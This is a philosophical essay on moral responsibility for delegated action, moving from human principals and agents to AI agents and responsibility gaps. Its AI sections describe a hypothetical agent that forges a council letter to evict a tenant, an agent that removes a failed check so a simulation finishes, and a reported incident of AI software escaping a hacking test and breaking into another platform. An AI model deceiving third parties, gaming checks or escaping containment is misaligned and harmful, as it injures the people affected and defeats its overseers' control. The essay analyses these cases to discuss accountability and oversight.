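Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that one person's free choice need not reduce another's blame. He compares two cases, loosely based on the television series *The Wire*, in which Stringer wants Mouzone dead.

In Lone Killer, Stringer aims a handgun at Mouzone and pulls the trigger, knowing there is a 0.8 chance Mouzone will die. Mouzone dies. In Testimony, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the partner of Omar, an armed robber who believes the death was an accident. From what he knows of Omar, Stringer judges that if Omar learns the truth, there is a 0.8 chance he will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. So Stringer tells Omar the truth. Omar wants revenge. He could resist the desire, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and shoots him dead.

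Most people would blame Stringer for the death in Lone Killer. Blomberg starts from the only things Stringer directly controls, his decisions and bodily movements. A person is responsible for one of these if he meets the usual conditions of freedom and knowledge, is capable of feelings such as guilt, and did not get his motives through manipulation. He is also blameworthy for it if it is wrong and comes from ill will or lack of concern. Stringer meets these conditions equally when he bends his finger in Lone Killer and when he moves his lips in Testimony.

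Blomberg then needs a principle that extends blame from movements to their results. Suppose someone is blameworthy for an action partly because he intended and foresaw that it would probably cause a certain outcome. If it does cause that outcome, in roughly the way he expected, he is also blameworthy for the outcome and for bringing it about. Anyone who blames Stringer for Mouzone's death in Lone Killer, and not just for bending his finger, seems to rely on something like this. Stringer can't control what happens after he fires, since a passing bird could stop the bullet, just as what happens after the conversation in Testimony is up to Omar. In both cases Stringer intended the death, foresaw how it would happen and caused it to happen that way.

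Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully blameworthy for the killing in both cases, meaning that he has no excuse and deserves blame in proportion to the harm he intended and foresaw. Omar is fully blameworthy as well. Blomberg need not say that Stringer killed Mouzone in Testimony, because "I didn't do it" can be true without being an excuse.

The argument depends mostly on the principle about outcomes. Some philosophers reject this principle because they think people deserve blame only for what they directly control, and whether a bullet hits is partly luck. On that view, Stringer is to blame in both cases for trying to kill Mouzone, so Omar's choice still makes no difference. An opponent who thinks Omar's choice protects Stringer from blame has to explain why the principle holds for bullets but not for people.

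### Attempts to break the symmetry

One explanation would be that nothing can cause a free choice. Stringer would then not have caused the killing, however accurately he predicted it. Blomberg thinks this has absurd implications for ordinary life. When a tourist asks a stranger for directions, the question causes the answer, even though the stranger could have walked on. He also imagines Stringer poisoning Mouzone's food while Omar has the antidote. Omar can decide whether the poison kills Mouzone, but if he withholds the antidote, the poisoning still causes the death.

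Someone might say instead that Stringer's responsibility in Testimony is second-class, because it derives from an earlier act. A drunk driver's responsibility seems to be like this. He may be unable to control the car because he can barely see the road, and we blame him for the crash because he chose to drink. Blomberg replies that the driver seems less blameworthy than a murderer because he was reckless rather than malicious. If he had got drunk in order to run down pedestrians, his responsibility for their deaths would not seem second-class.

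A more serious difference is that people are less reliable than guns. Omar cares about other things, and might give up if he saw a police car outside Mouzone's house. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias argue that a person is responsible for a result only if his behaviour was its most robust earlier cause, roughly the one that would still have produced it under the widest range of circumstances. When a second person intervenes, that cause will usually be the second person's own intention. Blomberg answers that Omar's vengefulness might be very dependable, and that agreements and chains of command usually make people more predictable. In any case, someone who murders with a very delicate device is still responsible for the death if he knows the device will work. Blomberg thinks robustness matters mainly because it helps people foresee what will happen.

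This is a good answer for Stringer, but it also explains why many principals are less blameworthy than he is. Few employers have studied their staff as closely as Stringer studied Omar. Blomberg accepts that courts may have good reason to let the first person off, because they judge after the event and often cannot tell what he foresaw. That is a reason to be cautious about convicting Stringer, but it does not affect what he deserves.

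The argument easily covers the owner who ordered the threats. Blomberg describes a similar case, in which Stringer, a gang leader, orders a subordinate to shoot Mouzone, and regards Stringer's responsibility as fairly uncontroversial. If the manager also broke the tenant's arm, which the owner neither wanted nor had reason to expect, the extra violence would not reflect her attitude and would not add to her blame.

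"Whatever it takes" is a harder case, because the principle covers what a person intended and foresaw. It applies if the owner thought threats were likely and was content with them. If they never crossed her mind, she was at most reckless or negligent. Blomberg thinks that reckless and negligent people can also be to blame for someone else's wrongdoing, though not fully. In an example he takes from the philosopher Holly Smith, a doctor carelessly fails to tell a colleague that the usual treatment for premature babies has a harmful side effect. The colleague uses it and a baby is harmed. Blomberg blames the doctor for both the colleague's use of the treatment and the harm. The owner who asked for lawful means would resemble the doctor if she had ignored warnings about the manager. Otherwise she would have no fault that could make her to blame for the threats.

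### Whether the principal must authorize the act

Omar was not acting for Stringer, and Blomberg's argument does not require an agreement between them. Some philosophers think it should require one. David Atenasio holds that one person is responsible for another's act only if she authorized him, openly or tacitly, to act on her behalf. Eric Wiland requires joint agency in which one person takes direction from the other, because he assumes that people can be responsible only for acts they perform, alone or with others. Stringer would not be responsible for Omar's act in Testimony on either account. That seems too lenient, since Stringer spoke to Omar so that Omar would kill.

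Delegates usually have an agreement with their principals, so the disagreement here is mostly about why the agreement matters. Blomberg thinks a command matters because the person giving it can foresee the result, whereas Atenasio thinks the agreement matters in itself. Suppose the owner orders threats but believes the manager is too timid to make them, and he makes them anyway. Blomberg's principle does not clearly apply, because the owner did not expect the threats. Atenasio can hold her responsible without further argument, and most people would probably agree with him. Blomberg could reply that the owner intended and caused the threats, and that his principle states only one way of becoming blameworthy for an outcome.

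Authorization is problematic when a principal orders something that nobody has the right to do. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, argues that a principal can transfer to a proxy only a power that she has herself. Someone who does not own a house cannot authorize an estate agent to sell it. Nobody can authorize a killing either, so a person who orders one does not, strictly speaking, kill by proxy. By the same reasoning, the owner had no right to threaten the tenant and so could not give the manager that right, which means the threats were not her act even if she ordered them.

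The owner could still be to blame for causing the act, because Garcia-Godinez's point is only about who its author is. But the point suggests that authorization in this strict sense cannot be the whole basis of a principal's responsibility, since otherwise the worst instructions would create none. Atenasio can avoid this problem because he uses "authorization" to mean an agreement that one person will act on another's behalf, and criminals often make such agreements.

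### Authority-based accountability

Saba Bazargan-Forward's book *Authority, Cooperation, and Accountability* (2022) gives agreements a different role. In its example Olympic Sabotage, an athlete, Contender, hires a man, Goon, to maim her rival, Victim. Goon promises to do it, and does. Blomberg's *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability* (2024) explains that, on this theory, the promise gives Goon a reason to maim Victim and a reason to disregard most of the considerations against it. Contender has taken over deciding what Goon should do, and Goon has agreed to carry out her decision. Bazargan-Forward calls them the deliberator and the executor.

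Because they have divided the work in this way, Contender's reason for wanting Victim maimed determines the purpose of what Goon does. Goon's desire for money only partly explains why Victim was attacked. A full explanation must include Contender's desire to win. Contender is therefore accountable for the wrongful purpose of the attack, even if Goon never learned what it was. This authority-based accountability covers only the purpose. Contender is also accountable for the attack itself, on the familiar ground that she caused it by hiring Goon.

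Bazargan-Forward thinks a deliberator can be accountable for the purpose without causing anything, because the purpose depends on the promise. In his example, Mastermind offers a small fee for the killing of a politician. Assassin accepts, but she has already agreed to do the killing for someone who pays much more. She soon forgets Mastermind and later carries out her original plan. Bazargan-Forward holds Mastermind accountable for the murder because Assassin did what she had promised him.

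Blomberg disagrees. He thinks Mastermind tried to have the politician killed and failed, although someone else succeeded. He compares this with a person who decides to go to the gym next week to sleep better, then forgets. That week she sees a poster of a muscular man and goes to the gym to look like him. She has done what she decided to do, but she isn't exercising to sleep better. An earlier decision gives a later action its purpose only if it helps to bring the action about, and Blomberg thinks the same is true of instructions to another person. He also points out that Contender could not change the purpose of the attack after it had happened but before Goon's trial. This is easy to explain if her reasons have to cause the attack, but would be puzzling if the promise were enough to give the attack its purpose.

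Bazargan-Forward's book anticipates some resistance to its verdict on Mastermind. In a passage Bernstein quotes in *Reasons and Luck*, he argues that philosophers disagree about moral luck, so we should not reject the verdict just because it was only luck that Mastermind's offer made no difference. Bernstein is not persuaded. She imagines two masterminds who each hire a killer, separately, to shoot the same politician. One killer's bullet hits, and the other's passes through the place where the politician had been standing. If accountability doesn't depend on causing the death, it is hard to explain why the mastermind whose killer missed should not answer for it too. Bazargan-Forward published responses to Blomberg, Bernstein and three other critics in November 2024, in the same journal as his *Précis of Authority, Cooperation, and Accountability*.

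Blomberg and Bernstein seem right about these cases, but Bazargan-Forward's theory does better where many people each do very little. Suppose hundreds of criminals give small sums to a fund for hiring a hitman, and no single donation is necessary or sufficient. It is hard to show that any one donor caused the murder, but Bazargan-Forward can still hold each donor accountable for its purpose. Blomberg is less sure about this case. He would also like to hold the donors accountable for the hiring itself, which might require a more sophisticated theory of causation or an appeal to their membership of a group.

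Under the theory, a delegate's act can also take on a purpose that the delegate does not share. In another of Bazargan-Forward's cases, the owner of a firm wants to promote men over women, and a manager promotes a man who fully deserves it. Bazargan-Forward thinks the owner's sexist purpose still attaches to the manager's act. Bernstein objects that this would condemn people who join a bad organization in order to reform it. Her example is a manager at a sexist firm who promotes women because they are well qualified, while the firm wants only to look fair.

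Under this theory, each owner's accountability in the case of the flat depends on what the manager promised. If he promised to make threats, the owner who ordered them is accountable for the fact that somebody terrorised a tenant for the sake of a sale. The manager who heard "whatever it takes" promised only to clear the flat. Everything he did to clear it was still for the sake of the sale, but he deliberated for himself about the means. Whether the owner is to blame for his choice of threats must therefore depend on something else, such as what she foresaw. The manager who promised to keep to the law broke his promise when he made threats, so the third owner has no authority-based accountability for them.

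### Lower risk further from the harm

Probability may explain part of the appeal of Hart and Honoré's principle. Suppose the owner's "whatever it takes" creates a 0.3 chance that the manager will threaten the tenant, and that threats have a 0.8 chance of frightening him badly. The chance that the tenant will be badly frightened is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 when the owner hangs up, and 0.8 when the manager starts making threats. If it is worse to impose a larger risk, the manager has done something worse than the owner. Blomberg rules out this explanation in his pair of cases by setting the chance of death at 0.8 in both.

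The earlier act can be riskier than the later one, however. Bazargan-Forward describes an act that has a 95% chance of leading a dangerous person to do something further and a 5% chance of leading a fairly harmless person to do it. Harm follows 95% of the time if the dangerous person acts, and 5% of the time if the harmless one does. The first act therefore creates a 90.5% chance of harm, with 90.25% coming through the dangerous person and 0.25% through the harmless one. If the harmless person is the one who acts, he imposes a risk of only 5%.

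Even when the principal's risk really is lower, that does not settle how much blame she deserves. A bad shot who intentionally kills someone is no less a murderer because he was likely to miss. Small risks also add up for principals who delegate often. If a property company gives the same careless instruction to 100 managers, and each independently has a 5% chance of resorting to threats, the chance that at least one of them threatens a tenant is over 99%. The company could hardly say that threats were unlikely, even though each manager was unlikely to make them.

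### How a delegate can wrong the principal

Most of this debate is about whether an intervening agent makes the first person's conduct less bad. Bazargan-Forward asks whether being the intervening agent makes the second person's conduct worse. In his main example, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a ride and damages property. Neither could have contributed to the damage without the other, but because the vandal acts later, she decides whether the worker's mistake will have contributed to a theft. If he saw her approaching on a security camera, he could only hope she would leave the bulldozer alone. He never has the same power over her, because he can give her an opportunity to steal but cannot make her take it.

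If the vandal takes the bulldozer and then escapes, the owners of the damaged property can demand compensation from the worker. Bazargan-Forward argues that we each have a claim that others not use our actions for wrongful ends we reject, when doing so would make us liable. The vandal violates the worker's claim, so she wrongs him as well as the property owners. If he had instead forgotten the parking brake and a gale had pushed the bulldozer into a wall, he would owe just as much, but nobody would have wronged him.

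Bazargan-Forward thinks that the vandal wrongs the worker even if the worker never has to pay, because being responsible for a wrongful harm is itself bad for him, and so is others being entitled to make him pay. He also thinks the vandal wrongs the worker even though the worker could have avoided the problem by taking the keys. Similarly, a woman who walks to an ice-cream parlour through streets full of muggers could have stayed at home, but anyone who mugs her still wrongs her.

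The owner who asked for lawful means has this sort of complaint against the manager, because he used her instruction, and perhaps her name, to do what she had ruled out, and she may now have to compensate the tenant. The owner who ordered threats has no such complaint, because the manager did what she wanted. Bazargan-Forward gives a case that resembles "whatever it takes". A man gets rid of his guns by throwing them from a car in a high-crime area, and somebody uses one to commit murder. Bazargan-Forward says the murderer wrongs the man, but that it would be hypocritical of the man to complain. An owner who said "whatever it takes" is in a similar position if she was careless about threats but did not want them. If she was content with them, the manager did not wrong her at all.

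The manager plausibly lets down the careful owner, but this can only be a small part of what is wrong with terrifying a tenant. Bazargan-Forward agrees that the wrong to the victim will usually be much weightier, but he also thinks the extra wrong could justify using more force to stop someone like the vandal. That is harder to accept, because it would be strange if bystanders could break her wrist partly to save a careless worker from having to answer for the keys. The argument also implies only that the later act is worse, not that the earlier one is better, and Bazargan-Forward leaves open whether an intervening agent reduces the first person's fault.

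### Sharing blame

Blomberg rejects what he calls the "pie model" of blame, the common assumption that there is a fixed amount to divide, so that if the manager deserves more, the owner must deserve less. In *Collective Responsibility and Acting Together*, Blomberg and Hindriks imagine someone who deliberately causes harm together with other people. If we replace the other people with advanced robots and keep her intention and contribution the same, there seems to be no reason for her to deserve more or less blame. So the other people's involvement did not reduce her blame. This holds whether or not the robots could deserve blame themselves.

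Compensation works roughly as the pie model describes, which may be why the model is appealing. If the threats cost the tenant £1,000 in moving expenses, he should get £1,000 once, and the owner need not pay any part that the manager has paid. The tenant's resentment doesn't have to be divided in this way. He can resent the manager for threatening him and the owner for ordering it, and he has no reason to resent the owner half as much because the manager was also involved. If experiments find that people punish a principal less when a delegate does the harm, those people may be relying on the pie model, or they may think that the principal intended or foresaw less.

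Blomberg and Hindriks go further and argue that doing wrong together typically makes each person more blameworthy. In one of their cases, two robbers plan a bank robbery together. In the other, two strangers act independently, one robbing the tellers while the other robs the customers, and each counts on the other's presence. Both pairs are responsible for the whole outcome, but only the partners are involved in each other's intentions. Blomberg and Hindriks admit that some people they asked saw no difference in blame. If they are right, an owner who brings in her manager and plans the threats with him may make both of them more blameworthy.

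### Choosing not to know

If a principal's blame depends on what she foresaw, she has a reason not to find out too much. The owner who said "whatever it takes" may have hung up because the manager was about to ask an awkward question. She can then truthfully say that she did not know about the threats.

One reply is to trace her ignorance back to the moment she chose it, as we trace a drunk driver's crash to his drinking. Blomberg's point about malicious drinking applies here too. If the owner hung up so that the manager could make threats without her hearing about them, her ignorance was part of the plan, and it excuses her no more than drink excuses the man who drank in order to run people over. If she hung up only because she was in a hurry, she was careless.

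Lawyers call deliberate ignorance wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the United States Supreme Court required that the person believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Banner, who has practised and taught criminal law, writes that cases about accomplices leave open whether wilfully ignoring a problem can be enough for liability.

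The owner who expected threats and hung up to avoid hearing about them meets both of the Court's requirements. The owner who asked for lawful means and did not check doesn't, because she only failed to ask and took no steps to avoid knowing. But if the tenant had rung her in January and she had guessed why, let the phone ring and then blocked his number, she would have become wilfully blind, even though her original instruction was proper.

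It is harder to say whether a wilfully blind owner is as blameworthy as one who knows. The answer may depend on what she would have done with the information. If she would have let the manager go ahead anyway, her ignorance made no difference to the tenant and only gave her an excuse, so it is difficult to see why she should deserve less blame. Another owner might have stopped the manager if he had told her, and avoided the conversation for that reason. She has more of a conscience, but she made sure she would not have to act on it. She seems somewhat less blameworthy than the owner who would have let him go ahead, and much more blameworthy than one who honestly had no idea.

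Choosing not to know can also be innocent or even admirable. A teacher who covers the names on essays before marking them does it to be fair to the pupils. The owner who hangs up, by contrast, protects herself and leaves the tenant to suffer the consequences. No principal can ask about everything, so how much an owner should ask depends on how likely something is to be wrong, how bad it would be for other people, and how hard it would be to find out.

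## Arguments over responsibility when the delegate is a machine

Suppose the owner gives the job to an AI agent instead of a manager. She connects it to her email, tells it to get the flat empty by March, and goes on holiday. The agent writes to the tenant, fails to persuade him to leave, and then sends him a forged letter in which the council condemns the building. The tenant moves out. If a manager had forged the letter, the tenant would know whom to blame. But it seems pointless to blame software, the owner never imagined a forgery, and the company that built the agent did not train it to forge letters.

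### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. Matthias observes that people usually decide who is responsible for what a machine does by asking whether it worked as its maker specified. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Everybody knows what a candle is supposed to do, and this knowledge gives the user control over it.

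A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias discusses lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. If one of them leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, the maker can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since the sale. Such errors aren't product flaws, because nothing can learn by trial and error without making some. If the lift uses a neural network, nobody can read what it has learned by inspecting it, so its makers can only test it and watch what it does.

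Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about war in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and blaming them for the choices of a system that learns would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer did not choose the target. Nobody can punish the machine, because punishment requires an offender who can suffer, and whose suffering would trouble us if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because we owe it even to our enemies that someone can answer for their deaths.

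The argument has four premises:

1. A person is blameworthy for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine sometimes lack enough control over what it does, or cannot foresee it.
3. The machine cannot be blameworthy.
4. There are no other candidates.

It follows that machines will sometimes cause harms for which nobody is blameworthy. Landslides do too, so the lack of anyone to blame is not enough to create a responsibility gap. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) argues that there is a gap only if a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. Himmelreich admits that this definition also covers harm done by animals, and doubts that responsibility gaps are always a moral problem.

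### A delegate that makes no free choice

When the owner used a manager, she could try to appeal to Hart and Honoré's principle because a second person had acted freely. If the AI agent is not a moral agent, there was no second person, so she cannot make that appeal. She is more like someone who lets a dangerous dog into the tenant's hallway, and nobody would excuse her because the dog decided to bite. *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) takes this view of weapons and concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us".

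A machine can be harder to predict than a person. An owner hiring a manager can ask for his references, and she has a fair idea of what an ordinary man would be ashamed to do, but she may not know what unfamiliar software will try. If she could not have foreseen that the software would commit forgery, she seems less blameworthy than an owner who hires a known bully.

The principal can seem both more and less responsible when the delegate is a machine, because the change affects two excuses differently. She can't say that somebody else did it, since the machine makes no free choice, but she may still be able to say that she could not have known what it would do, since it is unpredictable. One good excuse is enough, so her blame depends almost entirely on what she could foresee and control. If Blomberg's Symmetry Argument is right, this was already true when she used a human manager, because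 the manager's free choice never excused her.

Sparrow would disagree, because he thinks nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. He expects machines to be autonomous enough to relieve their commanders of responsibility, but not developed enough to bear it themselves. He compares them to child soldiers, whose commanders do not fully control them and who are too young to answer for what they do. This comparison seems to count against him. Most people would think a commander more responsible for the villagers his soldiers kill if the soldiers are children, because he gave guns to people who could not understand what they were doing. Sparrow might reply that we are blaming the commander for using children and not for any particular death. But if the commander knew that children with guns were likely to kill villagers, it is natural to blame him for the deaths too.

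### Responsibility for a risk

Himmelreich rejects the premise that users lack control. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen in any of them without that order. A commander who sends a drone to patrol a region controls whether there is a drone there that might bomb somebody, because it would bomb nobody if she kept it on the ground. She does not control whether it bombs one particular column of soldiers, because after the same order it might easily have bombed another target or none.

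Himmelreich compares this with a killer who has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but that is no defence. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because knowing that nearly all lifts perform well is no guarantee against errors. He seems to dismiss it too quickly, since someone who plays Russian roulette on another person also has only statistical knowledge, and it is enough to make him responsible.

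But the killer wanted somebody to die, and most principals don't want the harm their machines do. Himmelreich's other example is closer to their position. A mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. Himmelreich thinks the commander is answerable for her decision, meaning that she has to explain and justify it, and perhaps apologise, even if she is not to blame. Whether she is to blame depends on facts such as whether she was reckless or negligent.

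Himmelreich shows that someone who chooses to use a dangerous machine can be answerable for the risk, but not that somebody will always be blameworthy. If the drone's commander took a reasonable risk and everyone else did their jobs properly, nobody is to blame for the deaths of the surrendering soldiers, which is what worried Sparrow.

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, describes a self-driving car that takes a detour along a street striped with tree shadows. Its sensors detect a child too late, and it gives its passenger too few seconds to take over. Porter thinks the injury is attributable to both the passenger who delegated the driving and the people who designed and approved the car, although none of them had control at the time. Attributability here means only that it is fair to appraise how they made their decisions. They are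 blameworthy if they were negligent, ignored moral values when they assessed the risk, or had a purpose in delegating that did not justify it.

The requirement of a good enough purpose is demanding. An owner who lets unsupervised software write to her tenant exposes him to a risk just to save herself an afternoon of letters. She might be blameworthy on Porter's account even if a forgery was unlikely.

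### More than one gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that the debate has treated several problems as one. They use "accountability" for a duty to explain oneself, which Himmelreich calls answerability, and "culpability" for blameworthiness.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise with the flat |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The owner and the software company both acted reasonably, given what they knew |
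| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to others | The owner cannot tell the tenant why he got that letter |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their actions to the public | A council uses the same software for its own housing and cannot explain what it does |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm and motivated to fulfil it | The engineers think only about how many flats the agent clears |

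Different responsibility gaps need different remedies. A record of the agent's steps would help the owner explain the letter, but it would not make anyone guilty of sending it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that culpability gaps existed before learning machines. In a large bureaucracy, hundreds of people may contribute to a bad decision, each with a legitimate excuse. They think such gaps matter partly because people who can avoid blame have less incentive to be careful, and because victims may go without compensation. They recommend designing the whole arrangement of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons and capacities, an approach called meaningful human control.

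Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, disagrees both with pessimists who want to halt AI and with optimists who want to bridge the gap. Tigard thinks there is no gap to bridge, because moral responsibility is a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies. This is plausible for some of the gaps in the table, because people can learn to demand explanations from those who run a machine, and they can correct the machine or restrict what it does. It is less convincing about culpability. The tenant wants to know who deserves his resentment, and he still won't know after the software is retrained.

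### Choosing to take responsibility

Perhaps someone could fill the gap by volunteering. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, denies that a commander can make herself liable to blame and punishment this way. But Kiener thinks people can make themselves answerable, before or after the harm, much as they can give permission simply by consenting.

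It makes sense to treat blame and answerability differently here. A general who signs a form accepting blame for everything her drones do may have agreed to resign or pay compensation. But how much blame she deserves depends on what she did and how much she cared about the people at risk, and her signature changes neither. A duty to answer is more like a promise. If the owner tells her tenant, "My software did this, and I will find out why and put it right", she then owes him an explanation that she might not have owed him before.

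However, a duty that people must volunteer for does little to help a tenant whose landlord refuses it. A later book by Kiener (2025) also defends "strict moral answerability", the idea that some people must answer for a harm whether or not they were at fault. If anyone has such a duty, the owner who set the agent to work is an obvious candidate.

### Gaps that might be welcome

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that some responsibility gaps are good. Moral choices are often tragic, in that every option sacrifices something important. For example, a doctor may have one ventilator and two patients who need it. She can tell herself that the choice is not really tragic, pass it to somebody else, or make it and live with the consequences. If she passes it to a colleague, the colleague has to live with the consequences instead, but if she passes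 it to a machine, perhaps nobody has to.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, takes nearly the opposite view of war. Following Michael Walzer, Filler holds that people who use violence to prevent a greater evil remain responsible for the wrong they do, and that this responsibility must stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force. Filler adds that a commander who refuses to use an AI system that could reasonably have reduced civilian deaths may also have done wrong.

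Danaher's argument is most persuasive when all the options are bad and people have agreed beforehand on a fair way to choose between them. Even then, the hospital should be able to justify its rule to the family of the patient who dies, and the family might also want to know that someone found the decision hard. The argument doesn't help the owner of the flat, who wanted to sell in the spring and wasn't forced to choose between a forged letter and something equally bad.

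### Responsibility as a role

Another proposal puts less weight on finding someone to blame. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein, 2024) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating moral responsibility as a role that society assigns to encourage good behaviour. On this functionalist view, people and machines can share responsibility without settling whether machines have free will. Humans are responsible for designing, overseeing and updating the system, and the system is responsible for carrying out its tasks ethically.

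The machine's role means something only if somebody builds the machine to perform it. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues describe a method by Basti and Vitiello that puts ethical constraints into a system's training and has the system assess its decisions before acting. A trading program, for instance, would look for the largest profit that met conditions on where the money came from and where it went. Because such systems can act faster than people can supervise them, Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues also suggest using other AI systems to monitor them and alert human operators.

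A role can give someone a duty to answer for what a machine does and a duty to take care, but the person becomes blameworthy only by failing in one of them. Suppose the software company appoints an engineer called Ruth to be responsible for the agent's letters. If she starts the day after the forgery, she has a duty to find out what happened and explain it to the tenant, but she can't be to blame for the forgery. If she has had the job for a year and ignored reports of earlier forgeries, she is to blame for that neglect. If she investigated every report and fixed every fault she could find, she still has to answer for the letter, but she has done nothing wrong. If the company gave her the title without the power to stop the agent, it should not be able to shift the blame onto her.

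A machine can have a role only in the sense of having a job to do. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues accept that the responsibility people delegate to AI cannot focus on blame, and they leave ultimate responsibility with humans. Their proposal is a sensible way to divide the work of preventing harm, but it does not identify who, if anyone, deserves the tenant's resentment.

### Chains of AI delegates

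The owner's agent might delegate the letter to other agents. Suppose she asks for "the flat empty by March, lawfully". Her agent tells a second agent to get the tenant's agreement to leave by March, and the second agent asks a third for the letter most likely to make a tenant go. Each instruction is a fair summary of the one before, but "lawfully" has been lost.

Tomašev and colleagues worry that a small misunderstanding can travel all the way down a chain like this if every agent in it has a wide "zone of indifference". The term comes from research on human organizations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without asking whether they are right. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to challenge an ambiguous request, or ask a human to check it, even when it breaks no rule. They also want stricter "liability firebreaks" for acts that nobody can undo.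 These are roughly points at which someone has to take responsibility before the work continues, and sending an email would face a stricter one than drafting it.

Like a human manager, an AI agent can pass a task and the authority to do it down the chain. But if Garcia-Godinez is right that people can transfer only powers they have, none of the owner's agents had authority to forge a letter from the council, because the owner had no such authority to give. Blame cannot pass to any of the machines, so the owner can no more shift it to a chain of ten AI agents than to a single one. A longer chain may make the outcome harder to foresee, but whoever chose to use it can reasonably be held responsible for that.

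DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, explains why it matters that the machine faces no consequences. A scientist tempted to hide a failed check in a physics simulation knows that doing so could damage her career. An AI agent told to make the simulation finish might remove the same check, and it has no career to lose. Making the organization liable helps, but DeBardeleben argues that liability has to affect how people set up the system before it acts, or it will matter only in the inquiry afterwards. His main proposal is that the process that suggests an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. In the case of the flat, a person or a separate system could compare each letter with the owner's original instructions, including the word "lawfully".

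*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise attributes the ethical risks of AI to people displacing their own responsibility, and places moral responsibility "unambiguously in human actors and institutions". That rules out blaming the software but leaves open which humans to blame. *Behind the Paper*, a summary of another 2026 article, suggests examining how much initiative a system has, how far its decisions extend, who oversees it and who is responsible. An organization that can't say who oversees its agents and who is responsible for them should probably not use them for anything important.

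### What a principal can foresee in 2026

When Matthias wrote, the operator of a learning lift could honestly say that its behaviour was a surprise. By late 2026 it was public knowledge that AI agents sometimes choose illicit means. In July, for example, AI software escaped from an OpenAI test of hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the software "went rogue", because it was still pursuing its assigned objective. DeBardeleben adds that OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced attacks, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed.

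How much a principal can foresee depends on how specifically we describe the harm. Himmelreich says that anyone can foresee that mistakes might happen, but that is also true of anyone who hires a manager or buys a ladder. Nobody could have predicted the exact wording of the forged letter, but that doesn't excuse the owner either. His responsibility depends on whether he could have foreseen that an agent given a goal and an email account might deceive a reluctant tenant. A company that builds and tests such agents certainly could have, and an owner who follows the news probably could have. An elderly landlord whose nephew installed the software might not have, and a supplier who knew of the risk and didn't warn him would deserve more of the blame.

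Whether a principal is to blame depends on what precautions she could have taken as well as on what she foresaw, since every driver foresees the possibility of an accident. Reading a letter before it goes out takes a few minutes, so an owner who let the agent send letters unread has a poor excuse. Nobody can check everything an agent does, but the owner can insist on approving the few actions that affect the tenant directly. The July intrusion, for example, involved roughly 17,600 actions, according to DeBardeleben. If the owner knows that agents sometimes disregard their instructions, she can't rely on the word "lawfully" as much as she could with a manager she had good reason to trust.

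Companies that use many copies of the same agent face a further difficulty, because the copies may all behave alike. The property company whose 100 managers each had an independent 5% chance of resorting to threats should expect about five threatened tenants. If 100 copies of an agent each have a 5% chance of forging a letter, the company should still expect five victims on average. But in the extreme case, there is a 95% chance that no tenant receives a forged letter and a 5% chance that all 100 do. A year without complaints would be strong evidence that the managers were better than the company had feared, but very weak evidence that the agent was.

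Even with good precautions, a machine will occasionally do something for which nobody is to blame. Suppose that carefully supervised software deceives one tenant in a thousand, while human managers deceive ten in a thousand. Only the managers' victims would have someone to resent. Sparrow thinks we owe it to the people we kill in war that someone can be held responsible, and perhaps landlords owe their tenants something similar. But a tenant who did not know whether he would be deceived would have good reason to prefer the software, if someone had a duty to explain any deception to him and make up for it.

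## Arguments over what is lost or gained by leaving the means to others

When an owner's delegate treats the tenant well, the owner gets her flat back empty and has several afternoons free. Some philosophers think she has still lost something by not dealing with the tenant herself, while others think she has gained something besides the time she saved.

### Stewards, slaves and spare time

Aristotle saw delegation as a gain for people who could afford it. In the *Politics*, he writes that there is nothing grand about knowing how to give orders to slaves, so wealthy masters leave this to a steward and spend their time on politics or philosophy. These masters delegate both the housework and the decisions about who does it. Aristotle could reconcile this with his view that people's choices show their character by arguing that a choice about a law or a war shows more of a man than a choice about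 who should fetch the water.

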